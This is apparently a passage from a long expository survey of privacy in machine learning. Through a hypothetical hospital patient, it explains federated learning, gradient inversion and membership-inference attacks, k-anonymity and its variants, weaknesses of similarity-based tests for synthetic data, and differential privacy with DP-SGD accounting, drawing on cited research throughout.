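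These replies don't answer the point about purpose. The hospital could meet the strictest limit on leaks and then sell its model to an insurer that uses it to turn sick people away. This is a good reason not to present a formula as the whole of privacy, but not a reason to stop using formulas. The charge about motives is weaker. Companies can influence research by funding it, but that doesn't show that they shaped the definitions, and the Census Bureau, which doesn't sell advertisements, also adopted differential privacy.

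### Five notions

Most of the research in these surveys relies on one or more of five notions of privacy. Each sets a different condition for Ana's privacy to be intact:

- Confidentiality: only authorised people see her records.
- Anonymity: nobody can tie a record to her.
- Limited influence: the model would behave almost the same without her data.
- Resistance to attack: an adversary who tries to learn about her records from the model fails, or learns very little.
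- Appropriate flow: information about her moves only in ways that fit the norms of medicine.

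## Privacy as hiding the data or hiding whose data it is

If a hospital keeps Ana's file, with her name on it, in a locked cabinet, the file is confidential but not anonymous. The hospital could instead publish her test results with nothing that points to her, which would make them anonymous but public. Researchers sometimes blur the difference. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) note in their review, *Anonymization*, that the anonymization literature mostly uses "privacy" as a synonym for the confidentiality of a person's data, and they adopt the same usage.

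### Four ways to compute on hidden data

Ana's hospital has so few patients with her disease that it would like to train its model jointly with two other hospitals, but none of the three may hand over its records. Federated learning lets them train together without doing so:

1. A central server sends each hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital runs the model on a batch of its own records and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient.
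3. The hospitals send their gradients to the server and keep the records.
4. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

In a common variant, each hospital takes several training steps on its own before it reports the total change.

Secure multiparty computation hides more, because the participants learn only the result. Suppose the three hospitals want to know how many patients with Ana's disease they have in total, and Ana's hospital has 4. Her hospital splits the 4 into three numbers that look random, such as 371, 845 and 788. These add up to 2,004, or 4 if you ignore the thousands. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which split their own counts in the same way. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, again ignoring the thousands, although no hospital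 has seen another's count. Secure aggregation applies the same idea to federated learning, so the server can compute the sum of the gradients but not any single hospital's gradient.

With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A clinic could encrypt a patient's findings, send them to the hospital's model and decrypt the diagnosis that comes back, and the hospital would never see the findings. Such calculations take much longer than ordinary ones. Secure hardware is faster, and decrypts the data only inside a sealed-off part of the processor, which even the owner of the machine cannot normally read. But the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips.

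| Technique | What it hides | From whom | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The records | The server and the other hospitals | Each hospital's gradients and the finished model |
| Secure multiparty computation | Each participant's input | The other participants, unless too many collude | The result |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data during the calculation | Whoever runs the calculation | The result, to the holder of the key |
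| Secure hardware | The data during the calculation | The machine's owner and its other software | The result, to whoever receives it |

These techniques protect the inputs of a computation, but they don't limit what its output reveals. If the total is 10 and the other two hospitals have 5 patients and 1, those two can pool their counts and work out that Ana's hospital has 4. The protocol has still worked correctly, because the total and their own counts imply the answer. Ana's employer can also query the finished model for signs that it was trained on her record, even if the hospitals encrypted everything during training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) point out in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that secure aggregation alone is insufficient against such membership inference, which is why developers typically combine it with differential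 privacy.

### What gradients give away

Companies that use federated learning like to say that the data never leave the device. That is true, but the gradients do leave, and they depend on the data. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that someone who sees a gradient can sometimes reconstruct the training example behind it. The attacker starts with a random input *x*′ and a random label *y*′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to minimise

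‖*g*(*x*′, *y*′) − *g*‖²

where *g* is the gradient that the hospital sent and *g*(*x*′, *y*′) is the one from the attacker's guess. As the gradients converge, the guess comes to resemble the real example. Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel and sentences almost word for word. They used untrained networks, and they had altered the image network to make the search easier. Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack but reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3 to about 45 per cent. Noise with a tenth of the variance cost only three percentage points, but the attack still worked. Leaving out more than a fifth of each gradient also stopped it.

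In some networks the attacker can calculate the record directly, without searching. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds a number called the bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For a single record *x*, the gradient for the bias is some number *c*, and the gradient for the weights is *c* · *x*. Suppose Ana's record contains her age, 54, and her blood pressure, 130, and *c* is 0.02. The hospital then sends 1.08 and 2.6 for the weights and 0.02 for the bias. Anyone who divides the first two numbers by the third gets 54 and 130.

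Hospitals usually send the average gradient for a batch of records, which mixes the patients together. But if only one record in the batch activates a particular neuron, the division still recovers that record. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi observed that an attacker can then subtract the recovered record's contribution from the other neurons, which may leave one of them with only a single record's contribution, and repeat the process through the batch. A server that ran the training round honestly and only observed the updates recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128, and all of a batch of 64 rows from a table. The attack requires a first layer in which every neuron receives every input, and updates that each come from a single training step. Patients with unusual values are probably the easiest to recover first, because a neuron can separate a record from the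 whole batch only if that record lies at the edge of the batch.

An attacker who reconstructs a photograph can usually see whether the attack worked, but a wrong row of laboratory values may look just like a real patient's. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest server can remove this uncertainty. The server alters the parameters it sends out, and the hospitals use them without checking. It then uses a mathematical test to determine when it has isolated exactly one record, and it can recover the whole row, including the value the model was supposed to predict, which for Ana would be her diagnosis. Other attacks listed in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) combine several rounds of training or recover text from language models.

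Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, think that people overestimate the danger. They used the search method to attack modern image models, with an honest server that only looks at what it receives. They made the task easier by using one image at a time and telling the attacker its label. Only one of five standard image classifiers gave a partly recognisable picture, and three object detectors trained in the normal way gave nothing useful. Valadi and colleagues conclude that such reconstruction is improbable for modern image models, but they exclude cheating servers and attacks that exploit the first layer directly, and they leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of data. Their result therefore does not contradict the attacks on tables. Ana's hospital trains on rows of findings, and a simple network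 for such data often has the kind of first layer that the division exploits.

In a similar case, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden wanted to use federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, concluded in 2023 that combining their local models would disclose personal data, because each provider could, with difficulty, obtain some of the other's patient data from the models. It added that this might not be true of other forms of federated learning. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was therefore not extended, though Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technique.

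### Five patients with one diagnosis

If the hospital wants to publish a table of its patients, it can't keep the data confidential, so it has to hide whose data they are. The best-known test of whether it has succeeded is k-anonymity. Under the definition in Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002), a release passes if nobody can distinguish each person's information from that of at least *k* − 1 others in the release. To apply the test, the hospital chooses the attributes that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode, which researchers call quasi-identifiers. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives the formal condition that, for any combination of quasi-identifier values, the table contains either no records or at least *k*.

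The hospital can achieve this by generalisation, such as replacing "54" with "50–59", and by suppression, which means leaving out values that still stand out. It should also publish only one row per patient. Ana has three records, so a group of five rows could otherwise contain only three people.

Suppose that four patients of about Ana's age in her part of town also have her disease, as could happen if it has a local cause. Two groups in the published table then look like this:

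| Age band | Postcode area | Patients | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | North | 5 | Ana's disease (5) |
| 40–49 | North | 5 | Asthma (2), migraine (2), diabetes (1) |

A table of patient records is 5-anonymous if each row shares its identifying details, such as age and area, with at least four others. Ana's employer knows that she is 54, lives in the north of the city and has been a patient. Five rows match that description, so he has only a one in five chance of picking hers, but he still learns her diagnosis because all five rows contain the same one.

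*ℓ-diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, described this weakness and proposed that each group must also contain at least *ℓ* "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest reading, this means *ℓ* different diagnoses. Ana's group has only one, but the hospital could merge the two groups into one group of ten people aged 40 to 59, with four diagnoses.

Even with four diagnoses in the merged group, the repair gives Ana limited protection, because half of the group has her disease. If these five people are the only cases among the 4,000 patients, an outsider who knew only that Ana was a patient would have put her chance of having it at about 0.1 per cent. After reading the table, he puts it at 50 per cent. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) describes the same problem with a disease that affects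 1 per cent of people in a dataset and half of those in one group. It also notes that different values can be too similar. Four kinds of cancer count as four diagnoses, but the employer still learns that Ana has cancer.

A further condition, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance *t* of the mix in the whole table. This limits how much the employer can learn from finding Ana's group, but the limit is weak if *t* is large. Even *t* = 0 doesn't help if everyone in the table has the same disease, because then the employer only needs to know that Ana is in the table.

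All these conditions work best if the hospital can list the few things outsiders know. Gadotti and colleagues argue that this is often impossible for modern data, such as a person's shopping or movements, where an outsider might know any detail. If the table has enough columns, almost every record is unique, and the hospital has to blur the table so much that it loses most of its value for research.

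### Singling someone out

The GDPR mentions singling someone out but does not define it. Cohen and Nissim (2019) propose a mathematical definition in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. An attacker sees what the hospital has released and writes a description, such as "a woman of 54 who was born in Lima and is allergic to penicillin". The description isolates someone if it fits exactly one person in the original data. It needn't include a name, and the attacker needn't know who the person is.

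It would be natural to require that nobody can isolate anyone from the release, but no release could meet this requirement. Take a dataset of 365 people chosen at random. Someone who has seen nothing at all can write down "born on 15 March", and the chance that this fits exactly one of them is

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)<sup>364</sup> ≈ 37%

if we ignore leap years and assume that birthdays are evenly spread. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker with someone who guesses blindly. If a description fits a random person with probability *w*, the chance that it isolates someone among *n* people by luck is

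*n* × *w* × (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

For the hospital's 4,000 patients and a description that fits one person in a billion, this probability is about four in a million. An attacker who often succeeds with descriptions that rare must be using information from the release. Cohen and Nissim call this predicate singling out. A method of releasing data is secure against it if no attacker can use the output to isolate someone with probability significantly above the baseline.

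They prove that k-anonymity doesn't provide this security, under mild assumptions about the data and the method of anonymising. To keep a table useful, the hospital describes each group as precisely as it can. In a table with many columns, this description may fit almost no one in the general population but exactly *k* people in the data. The attacker only has to add a condition that about one in *k* of them would meet. With five people, the chance that exactly one meets it is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41 per cent, and with larger groups it falls towards 37 per cent. The baseline for such a rare description is close to zero.

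Differential privacy, which limits each person's influence on the output, protects against singling out. The proof links this protection to preventing overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold for people in general. A description that singles someone out is an extreme quirk because it fits one person in the data but almost nobody outside it. Differentially private procedures cannot reveal many such quirks.

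Regulators had reached the opposite conclusion. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, had written that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, while differential privacy "may not". Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that this disagreement might make readers doubt whether their definition captures what the regulators meant. They reply that their assumptions make the test easier to pass, because they consider only randomly sampled data and an attacker who knows nothing beyond the release. A method that anonymises data against everyone must at least work in that case.

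This reply supports using the definition to reject methods, but not to approve them. A method can pass the test when the hospital uses it once and fail when the hospital uses it repeatedly. Cohen and Nissim show that releasing a single exact count is secure, but that releasing enough counts lets an attacker isolate someone. A secure release can also disclose a diagnosis. Suppose the hospital publishes only two counts: it has five patients in their fifties from the north of the city, and all five have Ana's disease. Two counts are too few to single anyone out in Cohen and Nissim's sense, but the employer learns exactly what he learned from the 5-anonymous table.

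### The case for k-anonymity

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reject the common view that k-anonymity is obsolete. They argue that its guarantee is meaningful for every value of *k*, because an outsider's chance of picking the right record is at most 1/*k*. The hospital also needs to alter only the records that stand out, whereas differential privacy requires noise that protects everyone, including patients whose records look like hundreds of others. For published tables of individual records, they argue, strict settings ruin the data and loose ones guarantee almost no privacy. Some organisations have still used loose settings, with an epsilon above 50.

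Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also answer a more recent attack, which Cohen published in 2022. If a program generalises each value only as far as necessary, someone who knows its rules can sometimes work backwards to the original values. They reply that hardly anyone generalises this way, because finding the minimum takes too much computation. But they accept that the usual definition permits it, so they recommend a different one, probabilistic k-anonymity. It requires that an outsider who knows the method and has any other dataset with names can link a person in that dataset to the right record with a probability of at most 1/*k*. The hospital could achieve this by randomly swapping ages and postcodes within groups of similar patients, without changing the averages for the whole table.

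The new definition rules out the backwards reasoning, since any method that permits it would break the 1/*k* limit. But the definition is harder to meet than it looks, because "any other dataset", read literally, includes a list of names with diagnoses, and anyone with such a list could find the only patient in a group who has a particular disease. So the hospital must still either decide what outsiders might know or treat every column as a quasi-identifier and lose more detail. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez don't discuss Cohen and Nissim's theorem. The two results may well be compatible, because an attacker can write a description that fits only one patient without knowing which row in the table is hers.

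Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez concede that k-anonymity works badly for repeated releases. If Ana's hospital and a clinic she visited each publish a 5-anonymous table, she is in a group of five in each, but she may be the only person in both groups. If only one diagnosis appears in both groups, it is hers. They recommend k-anonymity for single releases of records and differential privacy for answering queries about data that stay with the hospital. This advice is reasonable if the hospital can be sure that nobody else will publish data about the same patients, but it usually can't be sure of that.

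### Synthetic patients and the closest real record

The hospital could also train a generator, a model that learns the patterns in its records, and publish a table of invented patients with similar ages, findings and diagnoses instead of the real records. Such synthetic data are not automatically anonymous, because a generator can reproduce the records it was trained on.

Many companies check for this by measuring how close the invented records are to the real ones. For a synthetic record *s* and the training records *T*, the distance to closest record (DCR) is

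DCR(*s*) = the smallest value of dist(*s*, *t*) over all *t* in *T*

The distance usually combines the differences between numbers, such as ages, with the number of categories that don't match. Before training, the company sets aside some real records, called the holdout data. It then calculates the DCR for every synthetic record and every holdout record and compares the 5th percentiles, the values below which the closest 5 per cent of each set fall. The synthetic data pass if their 5th percentile is at least as large as the holdout data's. The reasoning is that synthetic patients can't be copies of the training patients if they are no closer to them than other real people are.

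*The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data. Seven used distance to closest record (DCR), and others used related measures, such as the share of exact copies. Almost all claimed to comply with privacy laws, and five did not offer differential privacy. Some called data "truly anonymous" if it passed these tests.

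A table made up entirely of real patients can pass these tests. If the "synthetic" table is an exact copy of the holdout data, the two sets of distances are identical, so it passes every test. The 5th percentile can also miss near-copies of people like Ana. In a table of 4,000 synthetic patients, almost 200 could be near-copies of real ones without affecting the 5th percentile, and those could be copies of the patients with the rarest diseases.

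Ganev and De Cristofaro also attacked the tests. Their attacker can generate synthetic data, add records to them and see the resulting scores, as some companies allow customers to do. To find out whether Ana was in the training data, he runs the test for exact copies with and without her record added. If the number of copies changes, she was in the training data. This worked every time and took less than a second. In a longer attack, he submits a guessed record together with many copies of a record whose distance he already knows, so that he can work out from the score how close the guess is. He then changes one column at a time until the distance is zero. This attack recovered between 78 and 100 per cent of the outliers in the training data, depending on the generator and dataset. Training the generator with differential privacy didn't help, because the test still compared each submission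 with the real records and added no noise to the answer.

A hospital could prevent these attacks by publishing one table and keeping the scores to itself. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested whether data that pass the DCR test are safe even then. They paired each of three generators with each of three datasets, two from censuses and one from a bank, and produced more than 10,000 synthetic tables. In seven of the nine pairs, every table passed both the DCR test and a stricter set of three tests. In the worse of the other two, 12 per cent of the tables failed the stricter set.

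For each combination, Yao and colleagues chose 100 unusual records and tried to tell from a synthetic table whether a given record had been in the training data. Their attacker had his own similar data and practised on 1,000 generators, half of them trained with the record. They scored the attack on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In most combinations, the score reached 0.6 or more for a significant fraction of the records, and for some it exceeded 0.8. Tables that failed the tests were no more vulnerable than those that passed.

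The danger extended beyond unusual people. For one generator and dataset, Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records. The attack scored at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic table had passed. They also tested two diffusion models, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into records step by step. All 20 tables passed the DCR test. On most of them, an attacker who saw only the generators' output could identify more than 5 per cent of the training records he was tested on without mistaking any outsider's record for a training record. A larger average distance didn't reliably mean a lower risk.

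The most vulnerable record belonged to the only person in a census dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When that person was in the training data, 92 per cent of the synthetic tables contained someone from the Netherlands. When the person was left out, none did. The country therefore revealed whether the person was in the training data, but DCR missed this because country is one column among many and the synthetic Dutch people differed from the real one in other columns. If Ana were the only patient with her disease, its appearance in the synthetic data could reveal in the same way that her record was used, even if every synthetic patient who had it was a man of 20.

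Yao and colleagues want companies to replace distance measures with attacks of this kind, even though that means training many generators. Ganev and De Cristofaro prefer differential privacy throughout, including in any test that uses the real data. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* (Du and Li, 2025) compared eight types of generator on twelve datasets and found that a diffusion model produced the most realistic tables but carried a significant risk of membership inference. Applying differential privacy directly to that model would remove its advantage in realism.

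## Privacy as a limit on the influence of one person's data

Encrypting a hospital's records or removing names from them doesn't limit what a model trained on those records reveals about them. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, addresses this by comparing the model trained on all the records with the model the hospital would have got without one of them. If the two are hard to tell apart, nobody who sees the model can learn much that depends on that one record, whatever else they know.

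### The definition

A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *M* is a procedure that involves chance. Here it is the training, and its output is the model.
- *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in one item, such as the hospital's 10,000 records and the same records without one of Ana's. Either can be *D*, so the limit holds in both directions.
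- *S* could be, for example, all models that give Ana's diagnosis a probability above 0.9 when someone enters her findings.
- Pr is a probability that comes only from the procedure's own randomness. The definition makes no assumption about how likely any patient is to have any disease.
- *e* is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

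Suppose training without Ana's record has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model in *S*. If epsilon is 1 and delta is negligible, the chance with her record is at most about 27 per cent.

Delta has to be very small, because a procedure that publishes one full record, chosen at random from the 10,000, satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1/10,000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1/*n*<sup>1.1</sup> as a typical choice for *n* items, which is about 1/25,000 here. Even that delta would permit a procedure that publishes a random patient's record 40% of the time, though the usual training methods don't fail in this way.

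Survey researchers used a procedure of this kind decades before the definition existed. To answer a sensitive question, each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second coin. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

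### What an observer can find out

Suppose Ana's employer thinks it equally likely that the hospital did or did not train on a certain record. He then examines the model. Whatever he finds is at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely in one case as in the other, so by Bayes' rule his odds can change by at most that factor. Starting from even odds, he can reach a certainty of at most

*e*<sup>ε</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>)

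| Epsilon | Odds change by a factor of at most | Highest certainty, starting at 50% | Highest certainty, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

These figures are upper limits and assume that delta is zero. A small positive delta allows rare exceptions. The coin-flipping survey reaches the limits exactly, but an attacker on a trained model may fall far short of them.

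The same limit applies to tests of whether a record was in the training data. At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 5 per cent of the records that were not in the data can correctly identify at most 13.6 per cent of those that were. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, emphasises two further properties. Processing the output cannot weaken the guarantee, so the clinics can query the hospital's model a million times without raising epsilon, provided that nobody uses the records again. If the hospital does use the same records for another differentially private model, it can calculate a combined epsilon for both, which in the simplest calculation is the sum of the two values.

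### Clipping, noise and accounting

Engineers usually train differentially private models with DP-SGD, a modified version of the ordinary training procedure, stochastic gradient descent. It works like this:

1. Draw a batch of records at random. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each record enters the batch with a fixed probability, say 1 per cent, independently of the others.
2. Calculate a separate gradient *g* for each record in the batch.
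3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖), where ‖*g*‖ is its length.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C* to each number in the sum.
5. Divide by the intended batch size and adjust the parameters. The actual batch size would itself give something away.
6. Repeat, and work out the total epsilon for the chosen delta from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

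In a model with two parameters and a *C* of 1, if Ana's record produces the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The model probably predicts her rare disease poorly, which produces a large gradient, so clipping is likely to affect her record more than that of a patient with a cold. No record can move the sum by more than 1, and if σ is 1, the noise typically moves it by about as much in any given direction. If 80 records in a batch share a pattern, together they can move the sum by up to 80, and the noise hardly obscures the pattern.

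The model can therefore learn about common diseases without revealing much about any one patient, but for the same reason it may never learn to recognise Ana's disease if she is the only patient who has it. The loss of accuracy can be large even for common things. Cyffers reports that ordinary models correctly classify about 90 per cent of images in the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 39.2 per cent for a model trained entirely with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8.

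The last step, privacy accounting, gives a result that depends on the mathematics used as well as on the training. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which an older accounting method gave an epsilon of up to 3.43 and a newer one gave less than 1.96 for the same procedure. Both limits are valid, but the older one is looser. A hospital that switches to a newer method can therefore report a lower epsilon than last year without changing its model.

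### What counts as one item

An epsilon has no clear meaning until the hospital names the privacy unit, such as a record or all of one patient's records. The hospital also has to specify the adjacency, which is the way in which the two neighbouring datasets differ. There are three common versions:

- Add or remove: *D*′ has 9,999 records because one of Ana's is missing, or 10,001 because there is an extra one.
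- Replace: *D*′ has 10,000 records, but someone else's takes the place of one of Ana's.
- Zero out: *D*′ has a blank in place of one of Ana's records, and the blank contributes nothing to training.

Zeroing out a record gives roughly the same guarantee as adding or removing one, but keeps the dataset the same size, which simplifies the analysis of some training methods. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an epsilon of 1 under the add-or-remove version guarantees only an epsilon of 2 under the replacement version (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025, *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*).

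If two datasets differ in *k* items, the limit grows from ε to *k* × ε. Suppose the hospital trains with an epsilon of 1 per record, under the add-or-remove version. Ana has three records, so the limit for her as a person is 3. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the hospital used her data could become as much as 95 per cent certain, compared with 73 per cent if she had only one record. If he already knows that she was a patient and wants to know which of two diagnoses she received, the two datasets he compares differ by three records removed and three added. The limit is then 6, which allows him to go from even odds to 99.75 per cent certainty. For a patient with twenty records, even the limit on learning whether the hospital used them is 20, which is too high to give any useful protection.

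These multiplied values can overstate the privacy loss, and the hospital may be able to prove a lower value directly. It can also make the patient the privacy unit, for instance by sampling patients instead of records at each training step and clipping each patient's combined gradient. This is fairly easy if every record has a reliable patient number.

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting all of a user's data together whenever possible, but warn that strictly protecting a whole person is essentially never possible in practice, because someone would have to label every item with every real person it concerns. A person's secret may appear in emails that other people wrote. In the hospital, a doctor may have mentioned Ana's disease under "family history" in her sister's record, and a guarantee for all records filed under Ana's number doesn't cover that note.

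### VaultGemma

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Its developers used differential privacy throughout training. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the model was the largest trained this way whose parameters anyone could download. Its privacy guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers cut and combined documents to fill these sequences, so a long document may span several sequences and a short one may share a sequence with others. They also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. If the same sequence occurs twice, the copies count as separate units under the guarantee.

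This guarantee is strong for a fact that appears in only one sequence. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the sequence was in the training data can become at most 88 per cent confident that it was. But a 3,000-token document fills at least three sequences, so the limit for the whole document is at least 6. If the developers sampled the document seven times, the limit is at least 42. For a person named in fifty documents, it is at least 100, which is too high to give any meaningful protection. The report's introduction describes a model that is not overly influenced by "any single document or user's data", but the formal guarantee applies to single sequences, not to whole documents or users.

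The model won't necessarily reveal what those fifty documents contain. The developers took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount. The test is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but weaker evidence about whether the model learns facts that many documents express in different words. It does learn some of those facts, since it answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly on the TriviaQA quiz benchmark, compared with 40 per cent for a similar Gemma model without differential privacy. The developers estimate that VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models were five years earlier.

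VaultGemma therefore gives a real guarantee to a person whose name appears in a single forum post, but almost none to a politician. Few people would want a language model that contained no information about politicians. The difficult case is a private person whom many pages mention, such as the victim of a widely reported crime.

### Shuffled batches

Many published epsilons were calculated for a sampling procedure that the engineers didn't use. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently. Engineers usually shuffle the records and divide them into batches of equal size instead, because that is faster and suits their hardware. Martín Abadi and colleagues did this in the 2016 paper that made DP-SGD popular, and wrote that they assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

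Poisson sampling and shuffling protect Ana differently. Suppose there are 10,000 batches, and each record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering each one. Under Poisson sampling, there is a 37 per cent chance that a given record is never used, and an attacker can't tell from the other records where it might be. Under shuffling, each record is in exactly one batch, and the fixed batch size can help an attacker work out which. If every other record lowers its batch's sum by 1, a batch of 100 without Ana's record has a sum of about −100. The batch with her record, or with the blank that replaces it, contains only 99 others, so the attacker can identify it by its sum.

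Chua and colleagues calculated that with 10,000 steps, a σ of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, epsilon is below 1.96 under Poisson sampling but above 10.99 under shuffling. Ignoring delta, an observer who starts at even odds could reach 88 per cent certainty under Poisson sampling and 99.998 per cent under shuffling. With a σ of 1.3, they found that epsilon is below 0.031 under Poisson sampling and above 0.26 under shuffling, so shuffling is still much worse, but both guarantees are strong.

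These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows every other record and the data are ideal for the attack. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured the leakage of models trained on real datasets. They repeatedly trained models with and without a target record, had an attacker guess which models had been trained on it, and calculated the lowest epsilon consistent with the attacker's success. For a small image classifier with a claimed epsilon of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Across all their tests of ordinary shuffling, the leakage was up to four times the claimed epsilon. They acknowledge that the gap often appears only with small batches and strong attackers, but a worst-case guarantee has to hold under those conditions too.

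Some programs also shuffle incorrectly, for example by forming the batches first and then changing only their order. With a claimed epsilon of 0.1, that mistake produced a measured leakage of 1. Annamalai and colleagues examined public code repositories for ordinary training, without differential privacy, and found this mistake or a similar shortcut in 2.6 per cent of them. Engineers who add differential privacy to such code would have the same problem.

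The mismatch can be avoided by drawing batches with Poisson sampling. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this while padding small batches with blank records and dropping random records from any that are too large. The privacy accounting corrects for the dropped records. For the same amount of noise, the models were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling. VaultGemma's developers used this method, and blanks made up less than 2 per cent of their batches.

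Another option is random allocation, which assigns each record independently to exactly one batch per pass through the data. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) derives a simple formula for its privacy guarantee in a single pass. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) reports that random allocation can offer a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Poisson sampling. But noise is still necessary however the batches are drawn. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that below a certain noise level, neither shuffling nor Poisson sampling can keep a worst-case attacker from doing much better than random guessing.

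### Equal guarantees and unequal leakage

Two models can have the same epsilon, delta, privacy unit and training data and still differ greatly in what they reveal. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models further with DP-SGD, some on emails from the company Enron and others on invented author profiles. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move in each step, and adjusted the noise so that every model in a group had the same epsilon. They kept only the models that had learned their task well, then tested whether these would reveal secrets from the data, such as a phone number or an author's genre.

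At an epsilon of 8, some versions of Llama-2-7b gave the right genre for more than 80 per cent of the authors, while others got very few right. The differences grew with model size, dataset size and epsilon. Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased leakage, although engineers often recommend them for better accuracy.

The learning rate isn't part of the calculation of epsilon, because epsilon is calculated as if the attacker sees every noisy gradient, and what the engineer does with the gradients afterwards can't weaken the guarantee. A model trained with a learning rate of zero would learn nothing and reveal nothing about its training data, but it would have the same epsilon as one trained with a high learning rate.

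This is consistent with the definition, since epsilon is an upper limit and models may fall below it by different amounts. But it makes epsilon a poor basis for certifying models. A regulator might test one model with an epsilon of 8, find that it leaks little, and approve every model with an epsilon of 8 or less. Another model with an epsilon of 4 could leak more than the one the regulator tested.

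Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the problem. Hu and colleagues had quadrupled the set of author profiles by paraphrasing them, so several records contained the same author's genre. A limit of 8 per record is far weaker for a fact that several records repeat, much as it is for Ana. They also trained with shuffled batches but calculated epsilon as if they had used Poisson sampling. They argue that this doesn't matter because they treated all the models alike, but its effect on epsilon depends on the noise and the number of steps, so models with the same calculated epsilon may have had different true ones. These features may help explain why the leakage varied, but anyone who relied on the reported epsilon would still have been misled.

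### Whether choosing epsilon is the real difficulty

Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, reviewed 140 articles on how people set epsilon. Of these, 42 described systems in use, 32 at companies and 10 at government agencies or non-profit organisations. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for the public and non-profit group, compared with 0.1 in the 81 academic papers. The US Census Bureau used an epsilon of 35.62 for a set of business statistics. A quarter of the company deployments and 59 per cent of the academic papers had no stated reason for their choice of epsilon.

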